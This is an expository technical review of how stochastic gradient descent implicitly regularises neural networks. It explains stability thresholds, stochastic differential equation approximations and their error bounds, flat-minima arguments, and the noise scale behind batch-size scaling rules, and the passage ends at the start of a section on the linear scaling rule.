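# Implicit regularisation by stochastic gradient descent: small-learning-rate theory and why it breaks down at moderate rates

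## SGD, its learning rate and implicit regularisation

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the algorithm that, with its variants, trains most neural networks. It changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and it computes each step from a small random sample of the training data instead of the whole set. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so a great many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and those settings can disagree widely about new data. SGD ends at one of them. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training algorithm to end at some of these solutions rather than others, although nobody has added a penalty to the training objective to steer it there. (A penalty of that kind, on the size of the parameters for instance, is an explicit regulariser.)

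For a fair number of settings, theorists have worked out which solutions SGD reaches. Most of the proofs assume that the learning rate, the number that scales each step, is very small. Practitioners commonly use larger rates, and it is not obvious how much of the theory still applies.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With no explicit regulariser, the network fitted every training image and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then gave every training image a random label and kept the SGD settings the same. The network again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance level. A network that can memorise random labels could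 also fit the true labels and still do badly on new images. Its good performance with true labels must therefore owe something to the architecture, the data or the algorithm, and implicit regularisation is the algorithm's contribution.

### The loss, the two algorithms and the noise

Write w for the vector of parameters and ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on training example i, a number that measures how wrong the model is on that example. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

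L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

Its gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, also known as full-batch gradient descent, steps the opposite way:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇L(wₖ)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. SGD uses the same rule but steps along −∇L_B(wₖ), where L_B is the average loss over a minibatch B of b examples. In practice, SGD usually shuffles the data, splits them into n/b minibatches and uses each in turn. One such pass is an epoch. Many proofs instead assume that SGD draws each minibatch afresh from the whole training set.

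A minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, and the difference between the two is the gradient noise. Its covariance matrix, Σ, describes the size of the noise in each direction of parameter space and how its components vary together. For independently drawn examples, Σ is the covariance of the single-example gradients divided by the batch size b, so a batch four times as large halves the typical size of the noise. (*On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (Sclocchi and Wyart, 2023) instead uses Σ for the single-example covariance and Σ/B for the minibatch covariance.) The noise also depends on the parameters. If some w fits every example exactly under squared loss, every single-example gradient is zero there, and so is the noise. A model with too few parameters to fit every example has no such point, and SGD at a fixed rate then never converges, as *Fit without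 fear* (2021) notes.

The Hessian H(w) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a direction v of length one, vᵀHv is the curvature along v, the rate at which the slope changes as the parameters move in that direction. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the full training loss, which is the largest curvature in any direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use the word in this strict sense in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They do not claim that sharpness is related to accuracy on new data, though other authors do.

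### Linear regression ends at the nearest solution

Linear regression gives the clearest example of implicit regularisation. The model predicts wᵀxᵢ for an example with features xᵢ and label yᵢ, and its loss on that example is ℓᵢ(w) = (wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)². If there are more parameters than examples and at least one w fits all the labels, then infinitely many do.

The gradient of ℓᵢ is 2(wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, a multiple of the feature vector xᵢ. Every step of gradient descent or SGD therefore adds a combination of feature vectors to the parameters, so w stays within w₀ plus the span of the feature vectors, where w₀ is the starting point. Any two solutions that fit the data make the same predictions on it, so their difference is orthogonal to every xᵢ. The algorithm can therefore reach only one solution, and by Pythagoras it is the one closest to w₀. If training starts from zero, this is the minimum-norm solution.

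A linear model with one data point shows how the starting point affects which solution gradient descent and SGD reach. Let x = (1, 2) and y = 1, so that any w with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. From (0, 0), both algorithms can move the parameters only along the direction (1, 2), so they stop at (0.2, 0.4) and cannot reach (1, 0), which fits just as well. From (1, 1), they stop at (0.6, 0.2) instead.

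This argument does not depend on the size of η. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, as long as training converges to a perfect fit, the endpoint depends on the starting point and not on the step size or batch size. For SGD on one example at a time, where the update adds η(yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)xᵢ, *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) gives a sufficient condition for convergence, η ≤ 1/‖xᵢ‖² for every i. This condition limits the rate by the curvature of single-example losses. The regression result also shows that a prediction can hold even when an assumption used to derive it fails. Someone could prove the minimum-norm result through gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows as η tends to zero. That proof would not apply at ordinary rates, but its conclusion would still be true there.

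The learning rate doesn't affect the solution in that case because the gradients always lie in the same fixed set of directions. Gunasekar and colleagues took the data point (1, 2) with label 1, started from (1, 1), and ran natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that depends on the current parameters. Different learning rates led to different solutions. Neural networks are more like this case than the previous one, because the direction of each example's gradient changes as the parameters move.

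Zhang and colleagues drew two further lessons from the linear model. The first is that flatness, the property that much of the work on networks has concentrated on, cannot distinguish good solutions from bad ones in linear regression. The Hessian under squared loss is (2/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which doesn't depend on w, so the curvature is the same at every solution. The second is that a small norm doesn't reliably indicate a low test error. On MNIST, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After the team preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. These results come from different representations of the images, so they don't contradict the theorem, but they show that knowing which solution an algorithm selects is not enough to know whether it will test well.

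### Learning rate times curvature

In linear regression the rate decides only whether training converges. To see how, take a single parameter and the quadratic loss L(w) = ½λ(w − w\*)², whose curvature is λ everywhere and whose minimum is at w\*. The gradient is λ(w − w\*), and one step of gradient descent gives

wₖ₊₁ − w\* = (1 − ηλ)(wₖ − w\*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, a factor that depends on η and λ only through their product. Gradient flow over the same training time, η per step, multiplies the error by e^(−ηλ).

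| ηλ | Factor per step | Error after 1, 2 and 3 steps, from 1 | Error after 10 steps | Gradient flow's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 0.35 | 0.905 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0.001 | 0.223 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | 2.59 | 0.122 |

When ηλ = 0.1, the error decays smoothly and gradient flow describes it well. When ηλ = 1.5, each step crosses the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. Training converges faster than at 0.1, but gradient flow never crosses the minimum, so it gives the wrong sign for the error at every odd step. When ηλ = 2.1, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last, and the loss grows without limit. The stability threshold is ηλ = 2, or λ = 2/η.

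With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the two factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, and it diverges, although the flat direction still converges. A single direction with curvature above 2/η is enough to cause divergence on a quadratic, so stability depends on the sharpness, which is the largest curvature. The loss of a real network is only approximately quadratic, and only near the current parameters. Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training of real networks can continue at the edge of stability, with sharpness hovering around 2/η while the loss still falls over time.

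A learning rate η is small when η times the largest relevant curvature is well below 1, and moderate when that product is of order 1 and training still succeeds. The value of η alone therefore doesn't determine whether it is small. In one CIFAR-10 network that Cohen and colleagues trained along a close approximation to gradient flow, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. At those curvatures, a learning rate of 0.01 would give a product of 0.06 at the start and 22 at the peak.

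### Two meanings of "moderate"

The phrase "largest relevant curvature" can refer to the curvature of the full loss or of the minibatch losses, and this ambiguity causes confusion in the literature. SGD steps on minibatch losses, which can curve much more sharply than their average. The top eigenvalue of an average of Hessians is never larger than the average of their top eigenvalues, and it is much smaller when different examples curve most sharply in different directions.

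Suppose there are 100 examples with orthogonal unit feature vectors and the squared loss used above. Each single-example loss has curvature 2 along its own feature vector and none along the others. The training loss averages these losses, so its curvature along each feature vector is 2/100 = 0.02. With η = 1.05, the product of learning rate and curvature is 0.021 for gradient descent, which is small. For SGD with minibatches of one, it is 2.1, so each visit to an example multiplies the error on that example by 1 − 2.1 = −1.1.

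*Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) uses "moderate" in this sense. Its main theorem on SGD concerns nearly orthogonal data of this sort, with feature vectors of unequal length. The initial learning rate is just above the stability limit for the longest vector and below the limit for the rest, and is later reduced so that training can finish. Along the sharpest direction, η times the minibatch curvature is slightly over 2, while η times the full-loss curvature is only about 2b/n. The paper's comparison at the same moderate rate is therefore between SGD just past its stability limit and gradient descent far below its own.

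*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) measures the rate against the full loss, sorting rates by their size relative to the model's curvature at the start of training. Rates in the lowest range leave the curvature nearly constant early on, and those in the highest make the loss diverge. The range in between, the "catapult phase", often gives the best performance. The paper calls these middle rates "large", though they are moderate in the sense defined here. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) classifies rates by training behaviour instead of curvature: small rates converge, medium ones settle into a "chaotic equilibrium", and large ones diverge.

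The difference also appears beyond toy models. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 by SGD with η = 1/200, for which the threshold 2/η is 400. The sharpness of the full loss levelled off below 400, and at lower values for smaller batches. What counts as a "moderate" rate in a theorem therefore depends on which loss's curvature the theorem refers to.

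### Why small rates leave a puzzle

As the learning rate η shrinks, SGD approaches gradient descent. Training for a fixed time t, defined as η times the number of steps, takes t/η steps. Each step adds noise with variance η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the minibatch gradient in some direction. If the minibatches are independent and σ² stays roughly constant, the variances add up to ηtσ². A learning rate 100 times smaller therefore makes the standard deviation of the accumulated noise ten times smaller, and in the limit both algorithms follow gradient flow. This requires t to stay fixed, because even weak noise can add up over much longer runs. Since σ² is proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size, the noise depends on η and b through the ratio η/b, which Sclocchi and Wyart call the temperature.

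If SGD always behaved as it does at small learning rates, random sampling would reduce computation but make little difference to which solution training finds. Yet networks trained with small batches and larger rates have often performed better on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, reported that models got worse on new data when the batch grew beyond the usual range of 32 to 512 examples. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tuned the settings carefully and still found that small or moderately large batches could substantially beat very large ones, even with equal numbers of steps. This happened even where the large batches reached a lower training loss, so faster optimisation cannot explain it. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit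 Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that the learning rate that gives the best test accuracy is often larger than the one that gives the lowest training loss.

Raising the learning rate η improves test accuracy only up to a point. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that accuracy on MNIST rose from 96.8% at η = 0.001 to 98.5% at 0.05, then fell to 97.7% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 it peaked at 80.7% at η = 0.01 and fell to 60.9% at 0.1. These are single runs, and those with the lowest learning rates may have been undertrained, so the drop in accuracy at high rates is better evidence than the rise at low rates.

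Researchers disagree about how much of SGD's advantage comes from its noise. *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (2023) states that longer training can close the gap between SGD and gradient descent, which is hard to reconcile with the equal-step comparisons of 2020. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) reports over 95% accuracy in image classification without minibatch sampling, using longer training, gradient clipping and added explicit regularisation. This result shows that other methods can replace the noise, but the noise may still have an effect when those methods are absent.

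Both the noise and the finite step length disappear as η tends to zero, and the step length can influence the outcome by itself. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) argues that even full-batch gradient descent has two entangled biases, one inherited from gradient flow and one caused by the learning rate. When SGD at a moderate rate finds a better solution than gradient descent at a small one, the cause could be the noise, the step length, or an interaction between them.

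## Stochastic differential equations as a model of SGD (2015–2019)

Researchers can study the noise in SGD separately from the step length by replacing SGD with a random process that moves continuously. Between 2015 and 2019 they worked out which process to use, proved in what sense it resembles SGD, and drew conclusions from it about batch sizes and flat minima. Their work builds on an older limit theorem in which both the steps and the noise disappear.

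### Gradient flow is the limit at small rates

The older theorem belongs to stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that improve an estimate in small steps from noisy measurements. It makes precise the previous section's point that, over a fixed training time T (T/η steps), SGD tends to gradient flow as η tends to zero. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, compare results of this type to the law of large numbers, which explains why they hold. At η = 0.00001, SGD takes 1,000 steps in 0.01 units of training time. The parameters barely move during those steps, so SGD adds up 1,000 minibatch gradients at nearly the same point, and their average is close to the full gradient.

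Any bias of gradient flow towards particular solutions therefore carries over to SGD at a small enough learning rate. In linear regression, gradient flow started from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution. In linear classification, if the two classes are perfectly separable, no finite parameters minimise the logistic loss, and the parameters grow without bound. But their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Neither bias depends on random sampling.

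The maximum-margin case also shows a limitation of the limit theorem, which covers only a fixed T. Gradient flow converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/log t. To carry the result over to SGD, one first picks T large enough for gradient flow to come close to that direction, and then picks η small enough for SGD to stay close to gradient flow until T. A larger T may need a smaller η, so this argument does not establish what SGD does at a fixed η as T grows.

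### Matching the mean and covariance of one step

To keep the noise in the model, start from one step of SGD and split the minibatch gradient into the full gradient and an error:

wₖ₊₁ − wₖ = −η∇L(wₖ) + η(∇L(wₖ) − ∇L_B(wₖ))

Given wₖ, this step has mean −η∇L(wₖ) and covariance η²Σ(wₖ). The aim is to find a continuous random process whose change over a time η has the same mean and covariance.

The standard source of continuous randomness is Brownian motion, W(t). Its changes over separate time intervals are independent, and its change over an interval of length s is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s in each coordinate. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) combines a steady movement, the drift, with a multiple of Brownian motion:

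dX = m(X) dt + A(X) dW

Over a short time η, the solution X moves by about ηm(X) on average, with covariance about ηA(X)A(X)ᵀ. The mean matches that of SGD if m = −∇L, and the covariance matches if AAᵀ = ηΣ. This gives the SDE approximation:

dX = −∇L(X) dt + (ηΣ(X))^(1/2) dW

Step k of SGD corresponds to time t = kη. If there is one parameter, the gradient is 2, the noise variance is 4 and η = 0.1, then SGD moves by −0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. In the SDE, the drift over the same step is also −2 × 0.1 = −0.2. The noise coefficient is √(0.1 × 4) ≈ 0.632, and Brownian motion changes over the step with a standard deviation of √0.1 ≈ 0.316, so the standard deviation of the SDE's movement is 0.632 × 0.316 ≈ 0.2, the same as for SGD.

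Li, Tai and E proposed this equation in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015), and Mandt and colleagues independently proposed a version with constant noise the same year. Both derivations were heuristic at first. Matching two moments of one step doesn't by itself show that SGD and the solution of the equation stay close over thousands of steps, and the noise of real minibatches is not Gaussian.

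Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that the equation changes SGD in two ways: it replaces the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, and it replaces separate steps with continuous movement. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2026) isolates the first change by comparing SGD with a process that has Gaussian noise but still takes steps of length η. Over a fixed time, the averages of the two processes differ by order η². Moving to continuous time usually introduces an error of order η, which is larger when the learning rate is small.

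### What "approximation" means here

The randomness in SGD comes from the choice of minibatches, and the randomness in the SDE comes from an independent Brownian motion. There is no reason for one run of SGD to follow one solution of the SDE. The theory therefore compares averages over many runs. Let g be a test function, a smooth function of the parameters that grows no faster than some polynomial, and write E for the average over the randomness. The SDE is a weak approximation of order α if, for every such g and every fixed T, there is a constant C that doesn't depend on η such that

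|E g(wₖ) − E g(X(kη))| ≤ Cη^α for every k up to T/η

The test functions include powers of the parameters, so the mean, variance and all higher moments of the two processes must agree to within order η^α. A strong approximation would require the individual paths to be close.

For example, if the full gradient is zero and the noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability, SGD is a random walk that moves the parameter left or right by ησ at each step. The walk visits only multiples of ησ, while the solution of the SDE also takes the values in between. Both have variance kη²σ² after k steps, but their average fourth powers differ by 2kη⁴σ⁴. At time T = kη this difference equals 2Tη³σ⁴, so for fixed T it shrinks in proportion to η³.

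For machine learning, the most interesting test functions are training error and test error. Both jump when a prediction changes from wrong to right, so they are not smooth and the theorems don't formally cover them. Li, Malladi and Arora still use them in experiments.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The 2017 version of Li, Tai and E's first paper contains a proof, and *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* gives a more general one. The SDE approximation is a weak approximation of order 1 under these conditions:

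- SGD draws its minibatches independently of one another.
- The loss L is continuously differentiable, and its derivatives up to the third order, in a generalised sense that tolerates some kinks, grow no faster than a polynomial.
- The gradient of every minibatch loss is Lipschitz: between any two points x and y it changes by at most a constant times |x − y|. The constant may differ between minibatches, but all its moments must be finite.

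Li, Tai and E say the Lipschitz condition is probably the most restrictive. It caps the curvature of each minibatch loss over the whole parameter space, and even tiny networks violate it. For example, a two-layer network with one weight per layer can have the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², whose curvature along w₁ is 2w₂², which has no upper bound. If training stays inside a bounded region, one can alter the loss outside that region to satisfy the condition without changing any run of SGD. Networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, have a similar problem near the origin, where derivatives can become infinite. Li, Malladi and Arora note that the condition still holds if the parameters stay away from both the origin and infinity.

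The 2017 proof needed seven derivatives of the loss. The later proof has weaker smoothness conditions and also handles cases where the square root of Σ, which appears in the SDE, is not smooth. The square root may not be smooth where Σ has zero eigenvalues, as it does whenever there are more parameters than examples. Li, Tai and E first smooth the equation's coefficients by averaging them over a small ball around each point, then prove the bound and let the ball's radius go to zero.

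*On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) acknowledges that assumptions of this kind are very strong, but attributes them mainly to the available proof techniques and treats the SDE as useful even when they don't hold. This is plausible for the smoothness conditions but less so for the requirement that η be small, because the quadratic examples in the previous section show that gradient flow, the same equation without noise, is inaccurate at moderate learning rates even on perfectly smooth losses.

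The assumption of independent sampling is another gap. SGD usually shuffles the data, so its draws late in an epoch depend on the earlier ones. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, states that the existing theory covers no version of SGD without replacement on a finite dataset. He proposes a different continuous model, in which every epoch reuses the same Brownian path with its pieces reordered, but leaves a rigorous approximation theorem to future work.

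### From one step to T/η steps

The proof bounds the error of a single step and then shows that the accumulated error over all the steps is small.

Over one step, the mean movement of SGD is exactly −η∇L. The mean movement of the SDE over a time η is

−η∇L + ½η²H∇L + terms of order η³

where H is the Hessian. The extra term arises because the gradient changes while the continuous process moves, whereas SGD uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole step. The second moments agree up to order η³, and the third moments are of order η³ in both processes. One step of SGD and one stretch of the SDE therefore differ by an amount of order η².

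To add up these differences, Li, Tai and E construct hybrid processes that follow SGD for the first j steps and the SDE from then on. With j = 0 the hybrid is the SDE, and with j = T/η it is SGD. Two neighbouring hybrids differ in a single step. The effect of that step on the final average depends on the function

u(x, s) = the average of g(X(T)) if the SDE is at x at time s

If u is smooth in x, a difference of order η² in one step changes the final average by at most Kη² for some constant K. There are T/η such steps, so the total error is at most (T/η) × Kη² = KTη, which is the bound of order 1. The smoothness assumptions on the loss mainly guarantee that u is smooth.

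The constant K can be large because it measures how much a small displacement at time s matters at time T. For example, suppose a single parameter starts at w = 1 on a hill with loss L = −½w², and there is no noise. By time T, gradient flow reaches e^T and gradient descent reaches (1 + η)^(T/η). With η = 0.01, these are 2.718 and 2.705 at T = 1, a difference of about 0.013. At T = 10 they are about 22,026 and 20,959, a difference of over 1,000. In a valley with curvature λ, the difference is about ½ηλ²T e^(−λT), which fades as both settle at the minimum.

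According to Li, Tai and E, the constant C generally depends on the test function, T, the number of parameters and the Lipschitz constants, and they don't estimate it tightly. In their first paper, they fix T and then choose η small enough for the approximation to be good. They do not prove that the approximation holds at a given η for every T, and remark that counterexamples are not hard to construct. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019) extends the analysis to SGD as the number of steps tends to infinity. Such a result needs further conditions on the loss, as the hill example shows.

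The valley formula also indicates how small η must be. It equals ½(ηλ)(λT)e^(−λT), so over the time a direction takes to converge, when λT is about 1, the error is small only if ηλ is small. The formula tends to zero when T is much longer, but it assumes that η has already gone to zero, so it does not show that high curvature is harmless at a fixed η. There, gradient descent diverges once λ exceeds 2/η.

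### Gradient flow satisfies the same bound

Like the SDE, gradient flow is a weak approximation of SGD of order 1, even though it has no noise. The noise in the SDE has covariance ηΣ, so over a fixed time it changes the average of a smooth test function by an amount of order η. The first-order theorem allows errors of that size, so it would still hold if Σ were multiplied by ten. Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that any smooth noise term of at most linear growth, with bounded derivatives, gives an approximation of order 1. The theorem therefore can't support a claim that the SDE's noise captures an effect of minibatch sampling.

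The noise term could still make the constant smaller. Li, Tai and E reported lower errors with the correct covariance in simulations but left the analysis open. Ankirchner and Perko calculated the constants for gradient flow, for an SDE with the full covariance Σ(X), and for an SDE with the covariance fixed at its value at the minimum. They worked out linear regression in full for SGD that uses each example once, with the expected loss on new data as the test function.

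The table applies their formulas to a case with one Gaussian feature of variance 1, a residual variance of 1 and a starting point at distance 1 from the minimum. Each entry is the coefficient of η in the error, and a positive entry means SGD has a higher loss than the approximation.

| Batch size and training time | SDE with full covariance | SDE with constant covariance | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
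| b = 1, T = 0.5 | −0.092 | 0.092 | 0.250 |
| b = 4, T = 0.5 | −0.092 | −0.046 | −0.006 |
| b = 4, T = 2 | −0.018 | −0.009 | 0.052 |

With single examples, gradient flow is clearly the worst of the three. With batches of four and a short run it is the best, but only because two errors cancel. It leaves out the effect of discrete steps, which lower the loss slightly faster than continuous movement, and the noise, which raises it. In a longer run SGD spends more of its time fluctuating around the minimum, so the missing noise dominates and gradient flow is again the worst. The constant covariance does better than the full one at b = 4 because of a similar cancellation. When features have heavy tails and batches are small, the full covariance is the better choice.

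So the noise term usually helps in this example, though the first-order theorem doesn't show this. Ankirchner and Perko warn that the ranking doesn't extend easily to non-quadratic losses. They also stress that these results are limits as η tends to zero and give no estimate of the error at a given learning rate.

Li, Tai and E obtain a second-order equation by changing the drift so that the process descends L + (η/4)|∇L|² instead of L, which cancels the term ½η²H∇L in the error of one step. With the covariance Σ and somewhat stronger smoothness conditions, the total error falls as η². A wrong covariance would bring back an error of order η, whereas it doesn't change the order of the first-order equation's error. They tested both equations on two toy problems with one parameter and two examples, averaging 10¹² runs of SGD. The errors were proportional to η for the first-order equation and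 η² for the second-order one, even in a case that broke one of their assumptions. The second-order equation was also the most accurate in all six settings that Ankirchner and Perko simulated.

*Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) acknowledges that SDEs can break down at large η, but describes them as simplified models that should offer practical insight. It suggests that approximations of higher order than needed to capture the effects of curvature would add little.

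### Keeping the noise as the rate shrinks

Another way to give the noise a real role is to let it grow while η shrinks. Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, write the expected change in the loss over one step, up to smaller terms, as

−η|∇L|² + ½η² tr(HΣ) + ½η² ∇LᵀH∇L

The first term is the descent, the second is the effect of noise, and the third is the effect of a finite step on a curved loss. (The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries.) If Σ stays fixed as η tends to zero, the last two terms become negligible next to the descent, and SGD over T/η steps tends to gradient flow. If Σ grows as 1/η, the noise term is of order η, like the descent, while the finite-step term is still of order η². The limit is then an SDE whose noise doesn't vanish. It keeps the effect of sampling and drops the effect of step length, as the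 SDE was meant to do.

Since Σ is proportional to 1/b, making it grow as 1/η means shrinking the batch size b in proportion to the learning rate. A real batch must contain at least one example, so this is a thought experiment about a sequence of algorithms, most of which can't be run. Li, Malladi and Arora add that even with fractional batches the limit may not be the usual SDE. The skewness of the noise shows why. The third central moment of an average over b examples scales as 1/b², so one step of SGD contributes an amount proportional to η³/b². With b proportional to η, this is of order η, and the total over T/η steps doesn't vanish. Brownian motion has no skewness, so it can't reproduce this part of the noise. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, avoid this problem by assuming that the skewness shrinks as the noise grows.

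### Fluctuations around a minimum

Near a minimum the equation has a simple solution. Put the minimum at zero, let the loss be ½λw², and suppose that the noise has a constant variance σ². The SDE becomes

dX = −λX dt + √η σ dW

This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion with a constant pull towards a centre. Its mean decays as e^(−λt). Its variance v changes for two reasons: the pull shrinks it at the rate 2λv, and the noise adds ησ² per unit of time. Hence dv/dt = −2λv + ησ², and from a fixed starting point

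v(t) = (ησ²/2λ)(1 − e^(−2λt))

The variance settles at ησ²/(2λ). The exact variance of discrete SGD is close to this only when ηλ is small. Since the loss is ½λw², it averages ησ²/4 above its minimum, regardless of the curvature λ. Lowering the learning rate reduces this excess, which is one reason to lower it towards the end of training.

Li, Tai and E tested the stochastic differential equation model on the loss x², built from two examples that pull in opposite directions. SGD first descends and then fluctuates. For η = 0.005 and a starting point of 1, they used the second-order equation to predict that the change between the two phases would come at about 264 steps. The mean and spread over 5,000 runs agreed well with the prediction. The product of learning rate and curvature was only 0.01, so the test covers only the small-learning-rate regime, where the theory should hold.

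With several parameters, the covariance S of the fluctuations solves HS + SH = ηΣ. If Σ is proportional to the Hessian H, S is a multiple of the identity, and SGD spreads equally in all directions even though the loss is steeper in some than in others. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, SGD spreads less in the steep directions.

### SGD as approximate Bayesian sampling

Mandt and colleagues used this stationary distribution to connect SGD with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters given the data, instead of a single best estimate. If L is the average negative log-likelihood and the prior is flat, the posterior density is proportional to e^(−nL(w)). Near a minimum it is roughly Gaussian, and with one parameter its variance is 1/(nλ). SGD at a constant rate fluctuates with variance ησ²/(2λ). The two are equal when

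η = 2/(nσ²)

The curvature cancels, so a suitable constant rate turns the late iterates of SGD into approximate samples from the posterior.

The argument holds only if the SDE is accurate, the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance near the minimum, the loss is close to quadratic there, and the run is long enough for the variance to settle. With many parameters, the noise covariance Σ must also be a multiple of the identity, because the covariance of SGD has the form of the posterior covariance, H⁻¹/n, only in that case. If Σ is instead proportional to the Hessian H, SGD spreads equally in all directions while the posterior is narrow in the steep ones, so no single learning rate matches the posterior in every direction.

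The assumption of constant noise also fails when a network fits every example exactly, because the gradient noise then vanishes at the solution, as the previous section explained. The stationary variance derived here doesn't apply in that case. The sampling picture therefore suits very large networks less well than models that can't fit all their data.

### The noise scale and flat minima

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used an SDE to explain why small batches often give better test accuracy. They wrote the equation for the sum of the example losses instead of the average and matched the variance of one step. The strength of the noise is then governed by a single number, the noise scale:

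η(n/b − 1) ≈ ηn/b

When the batch is much smaller than the dataset, the noise scale is approximately ηn/b, which is the ratio η/b from the previous section multiplied by n. The factor n has a natural meaning in the Bayesian picture, where the posterior variance is 1/(nλ). If σ₁² is the gradient variance of a single example, the stationary variance of SGD divided by the posterior variance is (ηn/b) × σ₁²/2, so the noise scale measures how widely SGD spreads relative to the posterior.

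Smith and Le linked this number to test accuracy through the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a model assigns to the training labels after averaging over its parameters. For one parameter, a minimum w₀ of the summed and regularised loss F, and a regularisation strength ρ, the logarithm of the evidence is approximately

−F(w₀) − ½ ln(F″(w₀)/ρ)

Depth and flatness both increase a minimum's evidence. Making a curvature 100 times lower increases it as much as reducing the summed loss by 2.3. Smith and Le proposed that the gradient drives SGD towards deep minima and the noise drives it towards flat ones, so an intermediate batch size gives the best balance.

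The case for flat minima is clearest when the noise is Gaussian with the same constant variance σ² in every direction. The SDE then has a stationary density proportional to e^(−2L(w)/(ησ²)). If two minima in one dimension have equal depth and curvatures of 1 and 100, the flat one holds ten times as much probability because it is ten times as wide. If the sharp minimum is deeper, the flat one still holds more as long as the difference in loss is below about 1.15ησ². A larger learning rate or a smaller batch raises that limit.

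Minibatch noise doesn't meet these conditions. It differs between directions and changes with the parameters, as Smith and Le acknowledge. For its effect in real networks they relied on the experiments of Keskar and colleagues, who found wider minima with smaller batches. The argument also needs SGD to run long enough to move back and forth between minima, and the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height divided by ησ². The stationary density describes a fixed η and an unlimited time, whereas the theorem of Li, Tai and E covers a fixed time and a shrinking η. (Whether flat minima really do better on new data is a separate dispute.)

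Smith and Le's experiments support the role of the ratio better than they support this mechanism. Smith and Le trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 MNIST images. They used momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, and no regularisation. At a learning rate of 1.0, test accuracy after 10,000 steps peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. With training sets of about 20,000 examples or more, it also grew in proportion to the number of examples.

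The noise scale predicts this, but the best achievable accuracy fell once the learning rate exceeded about 3. If only ηn/b mattered, a larger batch would have made up for the higher rate, so something other than the noise scale affects the outcome at those rates. The advantage of small batches also shrank considerably when Smith and Le added a penalty on the size of the parameters.

In 2017, Jastrzębski and colleagues similarly argued that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size leads SGD to wider minima. Their analysis models the noise as Gaussian and has the same problems, since it assumes a fixed covariance and an equilibrium that training may never reach.

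### The linear scaling rule

This theory is most widely used to choose the learning rate for large batches. Splitting a large batch over many processors makes training faster, but only if the learning rate suits the new batch size. The linear scaling rule increases the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size and keeps the number of epochs the same. Malladi and colleagues trace the rule to experiments by Krizhevsky in 2014 and by Goyal and colleagues in 2017.

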